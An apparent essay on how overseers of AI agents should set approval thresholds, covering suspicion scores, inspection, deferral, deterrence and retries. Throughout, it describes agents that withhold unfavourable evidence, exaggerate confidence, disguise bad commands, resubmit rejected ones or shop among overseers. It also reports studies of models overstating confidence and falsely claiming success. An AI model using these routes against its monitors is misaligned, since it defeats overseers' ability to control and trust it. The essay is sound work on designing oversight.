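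A fixed limit on false rejections has a similar weakness. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which deals with monitors that read an agent's internal activity, describes two ways to set an alarm threshold: catch as much as possible within a limit on false alarms, or assign values to benefits and losses and maximise the difference. In the example here, a 5% limit works quite well for an overseer with d = 2 when L is 50, giving up only about 140 units, but it gives up about 950 when L is 100. A limit is easier to agree on than the value of a destroyed branch, but somebody has to revisit it when the stakes change.

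### Do real overseers move their cutoffs this way?

People respond to the share of bad cases. In *You shall not pass*, people checking identity documents became more lenient when fakes were rare, but were just as able to tell real documents from fake ones. Researchers treat this leniency as a problem because people miss more of the fakes. By the formula, some leniency is right when h falls. Whether the checkers went too far depends on how much harm a missed fake does.

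Language models can shift their cutoffs for worse reasons. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models act as overseers and approve or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The overseers were always shown a review that exposed the error. The researchers varied how much the recommending assistant appeared to say about its own checking, and whether each review carried a label naming the restaurant it described. Overseers caught at least 99% of the errors in every condition. But without the labels, false rejections rose from 39% with no account of the checking to 60% with a detailed one. The overseers had become more suspicious but no better at telling good recommendations from bad, since d stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7 over the same range.

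The formula can also be used to infer what stakes would justify an overseer's behaviour. When given no account of the checking, these overseers behaved as if a false acceptance were about 10 times as bad as a false rejection. With a detailed account, the ratio was about 70, although the stakes had not changed. Both figures are rough because the overseers made so few errors of one kind. The shift varied a lot between models. One Qwen model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two Claude Opus models changed much less.

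Chen and colleagues calculate that when half of the recommendations are wrong, the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% were wrong, there would be 99 good recommendations for each bad one, and a missed error would have to be about 1,500 times as bad. A level of suspicion that makes sense on a balanced test set can therefore be far too high when harmful recommendations are rare.

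The formula also assumes that the scores of good and bad commands are equally spread out, which may not be true of language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this on factual questions with a measure that equals 1 when the spreads match, and found values from 0.52 to 0.84. If the scores of bad commands were 1.5 times as spread out as those of good ones (a measure of 0.67) and d = 1, the best cutoff would rise from 1.18 to 1.51, and false rejections would fall from 11.8% to 6.6%. The overseer should then also reject the few commands that score below −3.1, because commands that look this innocent are disproportionately bad. An overseer with real data on its scores should use the measured curves and treat the formula as a first approximation.

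### A third choice

Many overseers can also inspect a command before accepting or rejecting it. Before the agent deletes the branches, somebody could ask the team whether anyone is using them, or run the command on a copy of the project. Suppose such an inspection lowers the overseer's payoff by k and always reveals whether the command is good. The overseer then accepts the good commands and rejects the bad ones, so inspecting a command with probability p of being good is worth pV − k on average.

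Inspecting is better than rejecting when p is above k/V, and better than accepting when the expected harm, (1 − p)L, is more than k, which means p is below 1 − k/L. With k = 0.1, inspecting is better than both for any probability between 0.1 and 0.998. A command with a 0.97 chance of being good loses 0.53 on average if the overseer accepts it, brings nothing if the overseer rejects it, and is worth 0.87 on average if the overseer inspects it.

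The band always surrounds the break-even probability, where accepting and rejecting have the same expected value. It narrows as k rises and closes when k reaches VL/(V + L), or 0.98 here. At that point, finding out uses up nearly all the benefit of a good command.

Computer scientists call this the reject option, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces to work by Chow and Hellman in 1970. The name is confusing here because "rejecting" a case in that literature means declining to decide it, often so that a person can. Chow's rule is to decline whenever the most likely answer isn't likely enough. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule for two possible answers. If declining carries a loss of c and any error a loss of 1, the system should decline when the probability of a given answer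 lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it decides only when that probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8. The overseer's band is lopsided because a false acceptance carries 50 times the loss of a false rejection.

Recent research on deferral, in which an AI system can pass a case to an expert, reaches the same principle for more complicated choices. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states that asking an expert is worthwhile when it cuts the expected loss by more than the expert's fee. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also lets the system buy advice for the expert, but the system must choose the advice before knowing what it contains. An expert who would be too unreliable alone can then become the best choice if the advice improves the expert's answers enough to justify its price.

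### What inspection does to false rejections

An overseer can combine inspection with its suspicion score by accepting commands whose estimated probability of being safe, given the score, is above 0.998, rejecting those below 0.1, and inspecting the rest. The net gains below are again per 10,000 commands, with h = 1%, L = 50 and k = 0.1.

| Distance d | Net gain, accept or reject only | Commands inspected | Net gain with inspection |
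|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,980 | 17% | 9,620 |
| 2 | 7,730 | 43% | 9,290 |
| 1 | 5,860 | 87% | 8,950 |
| 0.5 | 5,040 | Nearly all | 8,900 |

False rejections almost disappear. Even at d = 3, where the overseer is confident enough to reject some commands outright, it rejects only about one of the 9,900 good ones. Inspection helps most when the overseer is worst at telling good commands from bad. An overseer with d = 0.5 that inspects nearly everything does almost as well as one with d = 3 that can't inspect.

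An overseer with worse information should now consistently inspect more, provided the average command lies inside the inspection band, as 0.990 does. If 99.9% of commands were good, an overseer with a worthless score should still accept everything without inspecting it. For the commands in this example, though, an overseer worried about how much the agent knows loses much less by widening the range it inspects than by widening the range it rejects.

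The more good commands a suspicious group contains, the more an overseer gains by inspecting the group instead of rejecting it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success on tasks they have failed. A detector that flagged 10% of the runs found 72% of these false successes, while the best language-model judge found 13% at the same flag rate. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms. Suppose an overseer had 100 flagged proposals with the same mix. Rejecting them all would lose 50 units of useful work, while inspecting them all at k = 0.1 would use 10 units and keep the good ones. Inspecting such proposals is better than rejecting them as long as each inspection uses less than half of V.

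The burden of inspecting a command, k, has to include the reviewer's attention. At k = 0.5 the band runs from 0.5 to 0.99, so inspecting an average command is worth no more than accepting it unseen. Users who approve 93% of requests, perhaps without reading them, may be acting as if k is high. Inspecting 43% of 10,000 commands means about 4,300 inspections, and k may be much higher for the last than for the first.

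It also helps to inspect commands when the stakes are high, because the upper edge of the band, 1 − k/L, rises with the possible loss L from the particular command. If the agent wants to fix a typing error and the largest possible loss is 0.5, the edge is 0.8, so the overseer should accept the command without inspection if it is 99% likely to be good. The overseer should inspect the branch deletion, which has the same 99% chance of being good, because the possible loss is larger. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested this idea on agents that must decide whether to ask their user a question. Their agents compared the expected benefit of an answer with the burden on the user. They did at least as well as agents using the best hand-tuned alternatives, including fixed confidence thresholds, and up to 1.36 points better when the burden of a question was high.

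### When the probabilities or the inspector are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities it uses are correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that they can't be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in these probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case instead.

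Small errors near the edge of the band do little damage because inspecting and accepting are worth about the same there. An overconfident monitor does more damage. If it reports 0.998 for commands whose true chance of being good is 0.988, the overseer accepts them and takes on an expected harm of 0.6 per command to avoid an inspection that costs 0.1. An agent can cause this error on purpose by disguising its bad commands.

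Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a system to decline a case. The case may be ambiguous, with evidence that points both ways, or unlike anything the system has learned from. They count deliberately misleading examples as the second kind. The suspicion score handles ambiguity. But when a kind of command is new, a low score is weak evidence that the command is safe, because the overseer doesn't know which curve the score came from, so novelty is a separate reason to inspect.

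Inspectors make mistakes too. Suppose the inspector passes 5% of bad commands and blocks 5% of good ones. The upper edge of the band falls only from 0.998 to 0.997, but the lower edge rises from 0.1 to 0.75, because when many commands are bad, some get past the inspector and each causes a loss of 50. An imperfect inspector is still very useful for checking commands that are probably fine, but it can't make a mostly bad stream of commands worth running.

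*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a related rule for a junior AI agent that can hand its task to a more senior one. When the junior has no work left to do, it should hand over if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's chance of being right and γ is the penalty for handing over. With a perfect senior, this threshold is again the band's upper edge. If the senior is right 97% of the time and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls from 0.998 to 0.968. A junior with a 98% chance of being right should then keep the task, because the senior would replace its answer instead of checking it.

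### Inspecting the evidence that the agent supplies

Often the easiest way to inspect a proposed action is to ask the agent for more evidence. But the agent chooses what to show, so even an accurate answer can mislead. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening. One fact raises the chance to 40%, and a second brings it back down to 20%. The buyer rewards a seller of information according to how much the information seems to improve the buyer's forecast. The seller earns log 4 for revealing only the first fact and log 2 for revealing both, so it withholds the second. Similarly, a coding agent seeking approval to delete a branch could report that nobody has changed it for six months but omit that the branch's owner returns from leave on Monday.

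Their remedy is recursive inspection. Before the buyer decides whether to pay for a piece of information, it can buy information about that information, and so on down to a fixed depth. The buyer must remember everything it learns. In one of their examples, the buyer is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. It is offered evidence that legumes are toxic, then further evidence that boiling removes the toxin. If the buyer uses the second piece of evidence only to judge the first and then forgets it, the buyer chooses rice, which is worse than boiled legumes.

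Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before the buyer knows what it will be offered, recursive inspection has at least as high an expected value as any other procedure that follows the same rule about paying for information. The proof includes the price of everything the buyer purchases, so it doesn't imply that deeper inspection is always better. The proof also assumes that the buyer reasons perfectly about probabilities.

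They adapt the idea to training AI models, generalising Hubinger's market-making proposal. Several copies of a model add information in turn, and an evaluator who has seen all of it rewards each copy for how much it improved the decision. This version has a weakness that they call the cost of defence. Suppose a correct argument has a rebuttal that costs little to make, and the answer to that rebuttal is also correct but costs 100. No copy will make the original argument, because the rebuttal would defeat it and defending it isn't worth the cost. An overseer might reject a good proposal for the same reason, if proving it safe costs more than the proposal is worth. They hope to show that the resulting shortfall never exceeds the cost of defence, but haven't proved it.

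### Who should do the arithmetic

A language model acting as overseer may apply these rules poorly even when it has all the numbers. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied eight models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, that could act on their own prediction or escalate the case to a person. The best threshold for acting is one minus the ratio of the loss from escalating to the loss from an error, which is the upper edge of the inspection band. When not told how large these losses were, the models behaved as if they had very different thresholds, such as about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for GPT-5-nano. Telling one Qwen model that an error was four times as bad as escalating raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%, though adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. After the researchers trained it to write out the comparison of losses step by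 step, it chose correctly almost every time.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that models ask for expert help even when it can't improve their score. Seven open-weight models could answer multiple-choice questions themselves for one point each, or give up points to use an expert's answer. At the largest deduction, a correct expert answer left them with at most −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of their own scored 0. They still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions. The models could read the numbers and say which of two was larger, but when they had to work out the better choice from stated accuracies and deductions, they got it right only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time.

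In a separate task, the researchers let a simple rule that compared expected scores make the decision instead of the models. The answers stayed the same, and scores rose by 0.180 to 0.273 points per question. A cruder rule, which used each model's average accuracy and ignored its confidence in the particular question, did just as well. When confidence provides little information about the individual case, nearly all of the value comes from knowing the average accuracy and the penalties, which a developer can put into a few lines of code.

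## What changes when agents choose what to submit

The calculations so far use a fixed mix of proposals, but an agent that wants approval will respond to the threshold. It may swap one proposal for another, drop one that is unlikely to pass, or resubmit one that was rejected.

### A good proposal can hide a better one

Suppose there are two ways to fix a bug. A careful repair is worth 3 to the overseer and 4 to the coding agent. A fast patch is worth 1 to the overseer but 6 to the agent, perhaps because its developers rewarded speed in training. The fast patch is always available. The careful repair is available with probability q, and only the agent knows whether it is.

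If the overseer accepts anything worth having, the agent always proposes the fast patch and the overseer gets 1. If the overseer refuses fast patches, the agent proposes the careful repair whenever it has one, and the overseer gets 3q on average, which is better when q is above 1/3. At q = 1/2, refusing fast patches raises the average from 1 to 1.5, but it leaves half of the bugs unfixed when each could have had a patch worth 1.

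The overseer in this example knows exactly what the fast patch is worth, but not what else the agent could have proposed. Until now a rejection has been worth zero. Here it is worth 3q, because the agent may respond by submitting the careful repair.

Armstrong and Vickers (2010) study the general form of this problem in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*. Their original example was a competition authority that can judge the merger a firm proposes but can't see the mergers the firm passed over. The authority commits in advance to a set of acceptable mergers, and the firm picks its favourite available merger from that set, with no payments between them.

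In a 2008 draft of the paper, Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the overseer should reject some that would benefit the overseer. Setting the threshold slightly above break-even loses almost nothing, because the excluded projects are barely worth having, while the agent's next choice may be worth much more. The margin above break-even should widen as the agent's own gain from the project rises, because a project the agent likes very much has more alternatives ranked below it that the agent could submit instead.

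In one of their worked cases, the agent's gain from each option lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and the overseer's anywhere between −1 and 1. If the agent has two options on average, the overseer should accept an option worth 0.5 to the agent only if its own gain is at least 0.2, and an option worth 1 to the agent only if its own gain is at least 0.33. These thresholds exclude about 19% of the options that would benefit the overseer. If the agent has ten options on average, the overseer should exclude about 50% of them. The overseer may therefore need a wider margin above zero for an agent with more options, even if that agent's proposals are no worse. The margin can be narrower if the agent's favourite options also tend to be good for the overseer.

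The margin works only if the overseer sticks to it. When an agent reports that the fast patch is all it has, the overseer is tempted to accept, and an agent that expects this will never offer the careful repair. The overseer could ask for a list of alternatives, but the agent can leave some out or invent slightly worse ones to make its favourite look good. Strictness can also discourage the agent from looking for options. Armstrong and Vickers find that when searching takes effort, the overseer may do best to accept some mildly harmful projects to keep the agent searching.

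Accepting at random can do better than a fixed rule. Suppose the overseer accepts fast patches just under two thirds of the time, and a rejected agent can't come back. Proposing the patch is then worth slightly less than 4 to the agent, so it proposes the careful repair when it has one. At q = 1/2 the overseer gets about 1.83 on average, compared with 1.5 from refusing every patch. But if a rejected agent can return with the careful repair, as coding agents usually can, it will try the patch first, and the advantage disappears.

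### When a bad proposal is worth submitting

The fast patch was at least worth having, but an agent may also submit a proposal it knows is bad, hoping the overseer approves it by mistake. Let g be what the agent gains from approval and c what it gives up by submitting, whether or not the proposal passes. Submitting is worthwhile only if the chance of passing times g is more than c. The overseer can therefore deter every agent from knowingly submitting a bad proposal by keeping the pass rate for bad proposals below c/g.

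Tetenov (2016) uses this rule in *An economic theory of statistical testing* to explain why drug regulators rely on significance tests, which limit how often an ineffective drug passes by luck. The limit is usually a convention such as 5%, but Tetenov derives it from the company's finances. Tetenov's lecture slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), calculate the limit for an average drug. The final stage of trials costs $119.2 million and approval is worth about $802 million, so a pass rate below 14.9% for ineffective drugs is enough to deter companies from testing them. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, which lowers the limit to 2.7%.

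The best cutoff for a fixed stream depended on V and L, the overseer's stakes, but the pass rate that deters a bad applicant is c/g, which depends on the applicant's stakes instead. An overseer that knows exactly how much damage a command could do may still set the wrong threshold if it misjudges how much the agent gains from approval.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice to submit can matter. Suppose a drug trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run it, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average, so it runs the trial. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every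 effective one, 56% of approved drugs don't work, although the test hasn't changed. Cutting the pass rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5% would make companies lose money on average by testing them.

The rule protects an overseer that has no estimate of what share of potential proposals are bad. If the overseer does have an estimate, full deterrence is usually too strict. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, proves that a regulator in this case should set a lower bar, accepting some slightly bad proposals so that more good ones pass. As the estimated share of bad proposals approaches 100%, the best bar approaches the fully deterrent one.

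Agents are often unsure whether their own proposals are good. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, extend the argument to them:

1. An agent that expects at least to break even must have a chance of passing of at least c/g.
2. The chance that its proposal is bad and passes anyway is at most t, the pass rate for bad proposals.
3. So among proposals that pass, the share that are bad is at most t divided by c/g.

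If the pass rate for bad proposals is a quarter of c/g and the agents as a group aren't losing money, at most 25% of approvals can be bad, even if the agents' beliefs are wrong. That limit is far too high for an overseer with V = 1 and L = 50, which loses on average if more than 1.96% of the proposals it accepts are bad. To guarantee a share no higher than that, it would need a pass rate for bad proposals of about a fiftieth of c/g. The actual share of bad approvals may be much lower than these worst-case limits.

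A strict bar also deters good proposals. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) count it as an error when the maker of a good product never applies, just as when the regulator rejects one. In their model, companies apply only if their product meets a minimum quality, which rises as the bar gets stricter. Products that bring in little revenue relative to the cost of a trial, such as drugs for rare diseases, are especially likely to be held back. Suppose an overseer sets its bar strictly enough to deter bad proposals from agents with a lot to gain, and only 37% of good proposals pass. An agent whose submission cost is 40% of its gain from acceptance won't submit even a proposal it is certain is good. The overseer's rejection rate won't include the good proposals lost this way.

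### When submission is almost free

A drug trial costs millions, but an AI agent can write another proposal in seconds. As c falls towards zero, the pass rate for bad proposals must also fall towards zero to deter them. The next table shows how many good commands are rejected when the threshold deters all bad ones. It uses the suspicion scores from earlier, where d is the distance between the curves for good and bad commands. The last column assumes 9,900 good commands worth 1 each and no bad ones, because the threshold deters them all.

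| Submission cost as a share of the agent's gain | Good commands rejected, d = 3 | Good commands rejected, d = 2 | Net gain, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 24% | 7,560 |
| 5% | 9% | 36% | 6,320 |
| 1% | 25% | 63% | 3,680 |
| 0.1% | 54% | 86% | 1,360 |
| 0.01% | 76% | 96% | 420 |

Whether deterrence is worthwhile depends on how many bad commands would otherwise arrive. If only 100 would, an overseer with d = 2 can forgo deterrence and judge each command using the best cutoff, for a net gain of 7,730, which is higher than in any row of the table. If 9,900 would, judging them all yields only about 910 even with the best cutoff, so deterrence is better unless submission costs the agent well under 0.1% of its gain.

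When submitting takes little effort, the number of bad proposals is also likely to increase. Tetenov argues that their supply is almost unlimited, since anyone could think up thousands of worthless education reforms. Open-source maintainers already complain about the volume of AI-written submissions. The overseer then has to choose between a threshold that rejects nearly all good proposals and one that lets through mostly bad ones.

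The overseer can escape this choice by raising the cost of submitting. An overseer with d = 2 that keeps its original cutoff passes 26% of bad commands and 91% of good ones. A fee slightly above 26% of the agent's gain would deter agents that know their commands are bad, while agents with good commands would still submit them. The overseer's net gain would rise from 7,730 to about 9,010, before counting the fees.

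A deposit that the agent loses only if the overseer rejects its command would take less from honest agents. It would have to be larger, at about 34% of the agent's gain, but agents with good commands would lose it only 9% of the time. Their average loss would be about 3% of the gain, rather than 26%.

Tetenov considers an extreme version in which the regulator ignores the evidence and approves anyone who spends enough. This works if good proposals are worth more to their makers than bad ones, because the regulator can then set a price that only the makers of good ones will pay. With AI agents, the bad proposals might be worth more. The attacker behind a prompt injection may value a harmful command more than any user values a routine one, and a high fee would then screen out routine commands rather than harmful ones.

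An agent has no money to pay a submission fee, so its developers would have to replace the fee with something else, such as a penalty in training for rejected proposals. Rewarding agents for stating their confidence accurately is a related approach. A cap on submissions can also work like a fee, because an agent that uses a slot on a bad proposal can't use it on a good one. But a cap doesn't deter an agent that has only bad proposals, and it blocks useful work when an honest agent has more good proposals than slots.

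### Trying again

Bates and colleagues use American drug approval to show how much a second chance can matter. Suppose a placebo has a 2.5% chance of success in each trial. If the regulator requires success in two trials, the placebo passes 0.06% of the time. If success in either trial is enough, it passes 4.9% of the time. If the trials cost $50 million in total and approval is worth $10 billion, a company that tests a placebo loses $44 million on average under the first rule and gains $444 million under the second. The calculation leaves out lawsuits and other penalties that might follow approval of a useless drug.

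If a bad proposal passes with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, it passes at least once in n tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Tries | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

If every try costs the agent the full c, these figures don't weaken deterrence, because, as Tetenov points out, when one try loses money on average, so do many. Agents whose good proposals failed by bad luck will still find it worthwhile to pay again. But if the agent pays only once for all its tries, the overseer has to keep the total pass rate for bad proposals, across all tries, below c/g. With c/g at 10% and ten tries, each try must pass no more than about 1% of bad proposals. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus similarly conclude that when researchers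 test many hypotheses at once, the bar should rise with the number of tests if the cost of research is fixed, but needs no correction if the cost rises in proportion. Retries cost an AI agent very little, so its case is close to that of a fixed cost.

Banning retries also loses useful work. In the original stream, where 100 of 10,000 commands are bad, an overseer with d = 2 rejects 9% of good commands on the first try. If agents can resubmit once and each try is scored independently, only 0.8% of good commands fail both times, but the share of bad commands that pass rises from 26% to 45%. The overseer's net gain falls slightly, from 7,730 to 7,590. A third try lowers it to 6,960, and unlimited tries lower it to 4,900 because everything eventually passes.

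The overseer can do better than with a single try by allowing a second and tightening the cutoff from 1.34 to 0.7. It then rejects 24% of good commands on each try but only 6% on both, while 18% of bad commands get through, for a net gain of about 8,400. Scoring every command twice and deciding on the average raises the net gain to about 8,810. Retries do harm when the overseer discards the earlier result instead of using it as extra evidence.

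This depends on the second score containing new information. If the same monitor reads the same command and makes the same mistake, a retry changes nothing and the average is no better than one score. If the agent rewrites its command between tries, the second score contains some new information, but less than an independent score would.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to carry evidence from one try to the next when the agent can stop whenever it likes. The overseer keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each try, it multiplies the total by how much likelier the new score is for a good command than for a bad one. With d = 2, a typical good score multiplies the total by 7.4 and a typical bad score multiplies it by 0.14, so a bad result lowers the total that the next try starts from.

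For a bad command the multiplier averages 1, so by Ville's inequality the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the agent tries. An overseer that needs bad commands to pass at most 5% of the time can therefore set the threshold at 20 and allow unlimited retries, as long as it recognises the command each time and the scores are independent. About two thirds of good commands would reach 20 within two tries.

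The same method allows approval in stages. Suppose the agent pays 1 to enter. The overseer could grant access worth 2 when the total reaches 4, and further access worth 10 when it reaches 20. A bad agent gets the first with probability at most 1/4 and the second with probability at most 1/20, so on average it receives at most 2/4 + 10/20 = 1, which is what it paid. A coding agent, for example, might first get permission to run its command on a copy of the project and later on the real one.

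Some deployed monitors simply stop the agent or call in a person after a set number of denials. This caps n in the formula above, but it also stops honest agents that have been unlucky.

### Several overseers who can't see each other's rejections

A rejected agent may also take its proposal to another overseer. Suppose there are three overseers with d = 2, each using the original cutoff, and an agent tries them in random order until one accepts. At least one of the three will accept a bad command 59% of the time. Agents submit each bad command to an average of 2.3 overseers and each good one to 1.1, so the harmful share of the commands each overseer sees rises from 1% to 2.1%. At these stakes, accepting the average command no longer breaks even.

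Even if the agent knows nothing about its command, the command's arrival is evidence against it, because other overseers may have already rejected it. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (Akkar, 2025) studies this problem for a seller who approaches one buyer after another. It cites the real case of HBOS, a British bank whose collapse regulators partly blamed on lending to borrowers whom better established banks had turned away.

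Akkar asks whether adding buyers helps. Each one brings new information but may be seeing something that others have rejected. The answer depends on how strong a buyer's favourable evidence can be. If there is no limit, a large enough market sorts good from bad almost perfectly. If there is a limit, adding buyers eventually makes the outcome worse, until it is no better than if none of them had any information.

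Suspicion scores that follow bell curves with equal spreads for good and bad commands meet the first condition, because a low enough score is overwhelming evidence that a command is good. A monitor fails the condition if its best possible verdict is "no problem found", since that isn't overwhelming evidence. A monitor also fails if its scores are more spread out for bad commands, because a very low score then suggests that the command is bad. With monitors like these, letting an agent consult one monitor after another can be worse than having a single overseer.

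Giving overseers more information can also make outcomes worse. Akkar finds that extra information helps when it leads a buyer to reject something it was about to accept, but usually does harm when it leads a buyer to accept something it was about to reject, because the buyer doesn't know how many others saw bad signs and refused. A regulator who could control what buyers learn would want them to buy only if they would still do so knowing that everyone else had refused. For AI overseers, a shared record of rejections would be less drastic, since each overseer could count the earlier refusals instead of assuming that all the others had refused.

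## Raising the bar when agents report their own confidence

An overseer that can't tell good commands from bad ones could ask the agent, which often can. A coding agent might report a 90% chance that its command will work, and the overseer might accept every command whose reported confidence meets a threshold. But an agent trying to get its commands accepted has a reason to exaggerate. Whether a higher threshold can make up for this depends on how much the agent loses by exaggerating.

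### When exaggeration is free

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel published the classic model in 1982. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) summarises their finding that messages reveal less as the sender's goals move further from the receiver's, until they reveal nothing. An agent that always wants approval is an extreme case. Every such agent reports confidence of at least 0.9 if that is the threshold, and at least 0.99 if the overseer raises it to 0.99, so the overseer learns nothing from the reports.

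Concern for its reputation may not stop an agent from exaggerating its confidence, even if the agent expects to be asked again. In Arghal and colleagues' model, a user decides twice whether to hand a task to an agent, which earns a fee each time the user does. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. A user who believed the agent was honest would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

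They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. In a second test, the model answered real mathematics questions and had to judge its own accuracy. The incentives of the game widened the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy from about 10 percentage points to 19. When it reported confidence of at least 0.9, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it.

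Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the reports in the first test at face value would lose 68% of the gains from delegating. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could recover less than a third of that loss, because the model reports the same high confidence for both good and bad tasks, and the user still couldn't tell them apart.

Messages reveal more if lying carries a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a sender who is penalized for misrepresenting what he knows. He still almost always exaggerates, and however large the penalty, some senders with different information all send the same top messages. But the messages carry some information, and the amount depends on the size of the penalty. In a laboratory experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), senders could talk for free or burn money to make their claims more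 credible. They preferred free talk, which tended to break down only as the two sides' interests diverged. Kartik's model fitted the results best.

### Making inaccuracy costly

Developers can penalize lying by scoring each report against what happens. The outcome is 1 if the command works and 0 if it fails. Agents gain by exaggerating if the penalty is simply the distance between the report and the outcome. An agent with a 0.7 chance of success receives an average penalty of 0.42 if it reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if it reports 1.

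Squaring the distance solves the problem. The same agent now loses 0.21 on average if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.9 and 0.30 if it reports 1. In general, an agent that has a chance p of success and reports r has an expected penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The agent can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when the report is honest. This penalty, the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, which means that no other report does better on average than an honest one. The log score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln(r) if the command works and −ln(1 − r) if it fails, so the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite.

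A proper score guarantees honesty only if the agent cares about nothing else. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a private banquet hall. A forecaster related to the hall's owner may overstate it, even with a proper score. Boutilier proposes adjusting the forecaster's pay so that pay and private benefit add up to a proper score. For an AI agent, that could mean deducting from its score exactly what approval is worth to it.

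### The reserve report

Lovén and Tarkoma leave the agent's incentives alone and adjust the threshold instead. Their agent knows its chance of success p and reports r. Under the Brier score, it loses β(r − p)² on average for inaccuracy, and it gains γ if the overseer approves. The right threshold follows in four steps:

1. An agent whose p is at or above the threshold t reports honestly and gets approval.
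2. An agent below t can report honestly and get nothing, or report exactly t and get γ − β(t − p)².
3. Exaggerating is worthwhile if t − p is less than √(γ/β). So every agent with p above t − √(γ/β) gets approval.
4. The overseer wants to approve the agents above the break-even probability and no others. It should therefore set t at the break-even probability plus √(γ/β).

This threshold is the reserve report, the reported confidence at which exaggerating costs a break-even agent exactly what approval is worth to it.

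Suppose V is 3 and L is 2, so the break-even probability is 0.4, and suppose γ/β is 0.09. The reserve report is then 0.7. Agents with chances between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7, and those above 0.7 report honestly. An agent with a chance of 0.35 would have to exaggerate by 0.35, which would lose it 0.1225β and gain it only 0.09β, so it reports honestly and the overseer turns it down. The overseer therefore accepts every command worth accepting and no others, as it would if it could see p.

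The margin of 0.3 therefore doesn't prevent any useful work. It is needed because the agent gains from approval. If the agent gained nothing from approval, the right margin would be zero, even though the agent would still know p and the overseer wouldn't.

The overseer loses some value if the margin is the wrong size. Accepting a command is worth (V + L)(p − 0.4) on average. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, accepting only the commands with p above 0.4 gains an average of 0.18(V + L) per command. The table shows how much of that gain the overseer loses at other thresholds.

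| Threshold | Agents that get approval | Mistake | Loss per command | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Above 0.1 | Accepts bad bets from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.045(V + L) | 25% |
| 0.6 | Above 0.3 | Accepts bad bets from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.005(V + L) | 3% |
| 0.7 | Above 0.4 | None | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 | Above 0.5 | Rejects good bets from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.005(V + L) | 3% |
| 1.0 | Above 0.7 | Rejects good bets from 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.045(V + L) | 25% |

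A naive overseer that sets its threshold at the break-even probability loses a quarter of the possible gain. Small errors in the threshold in either direction do little damage, because the commands the overseer misjudges are close to break-even.

The reserve report doesn't depend on the mix of agents, whereas the dealer's spread depended on the share of informed customers and the best cutoff for suspicion scores depended on the harmful share. It comes from the choice facing an agent exactly at break-even, so it doesn't matter how many agents are better or worse. Lovén and Tarkoma contrast this with the reserve price in an auction, which the seller has to base on how bidders' valuations are distributed. The mix of agents affects only how much a badly set threshold loses.

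The agent's reports are inaccurate even though the overseer's decisions are right. In the example, commands with a reported confidence of exactly 0.7 succeed only 55% of the time. An overseer that noticed this and raised its threshold to 0.85 to make up the difference would reject commands with chances of success between 0.4 and 0.55, all of which are worth accepting. Lovén and Tarkoma note that the inaccuracy matters when someone else, such as a clinician reading a triage score, relies on the number. Charging the agent for approval would make the reports honest but would not improve the overseer's decisions.

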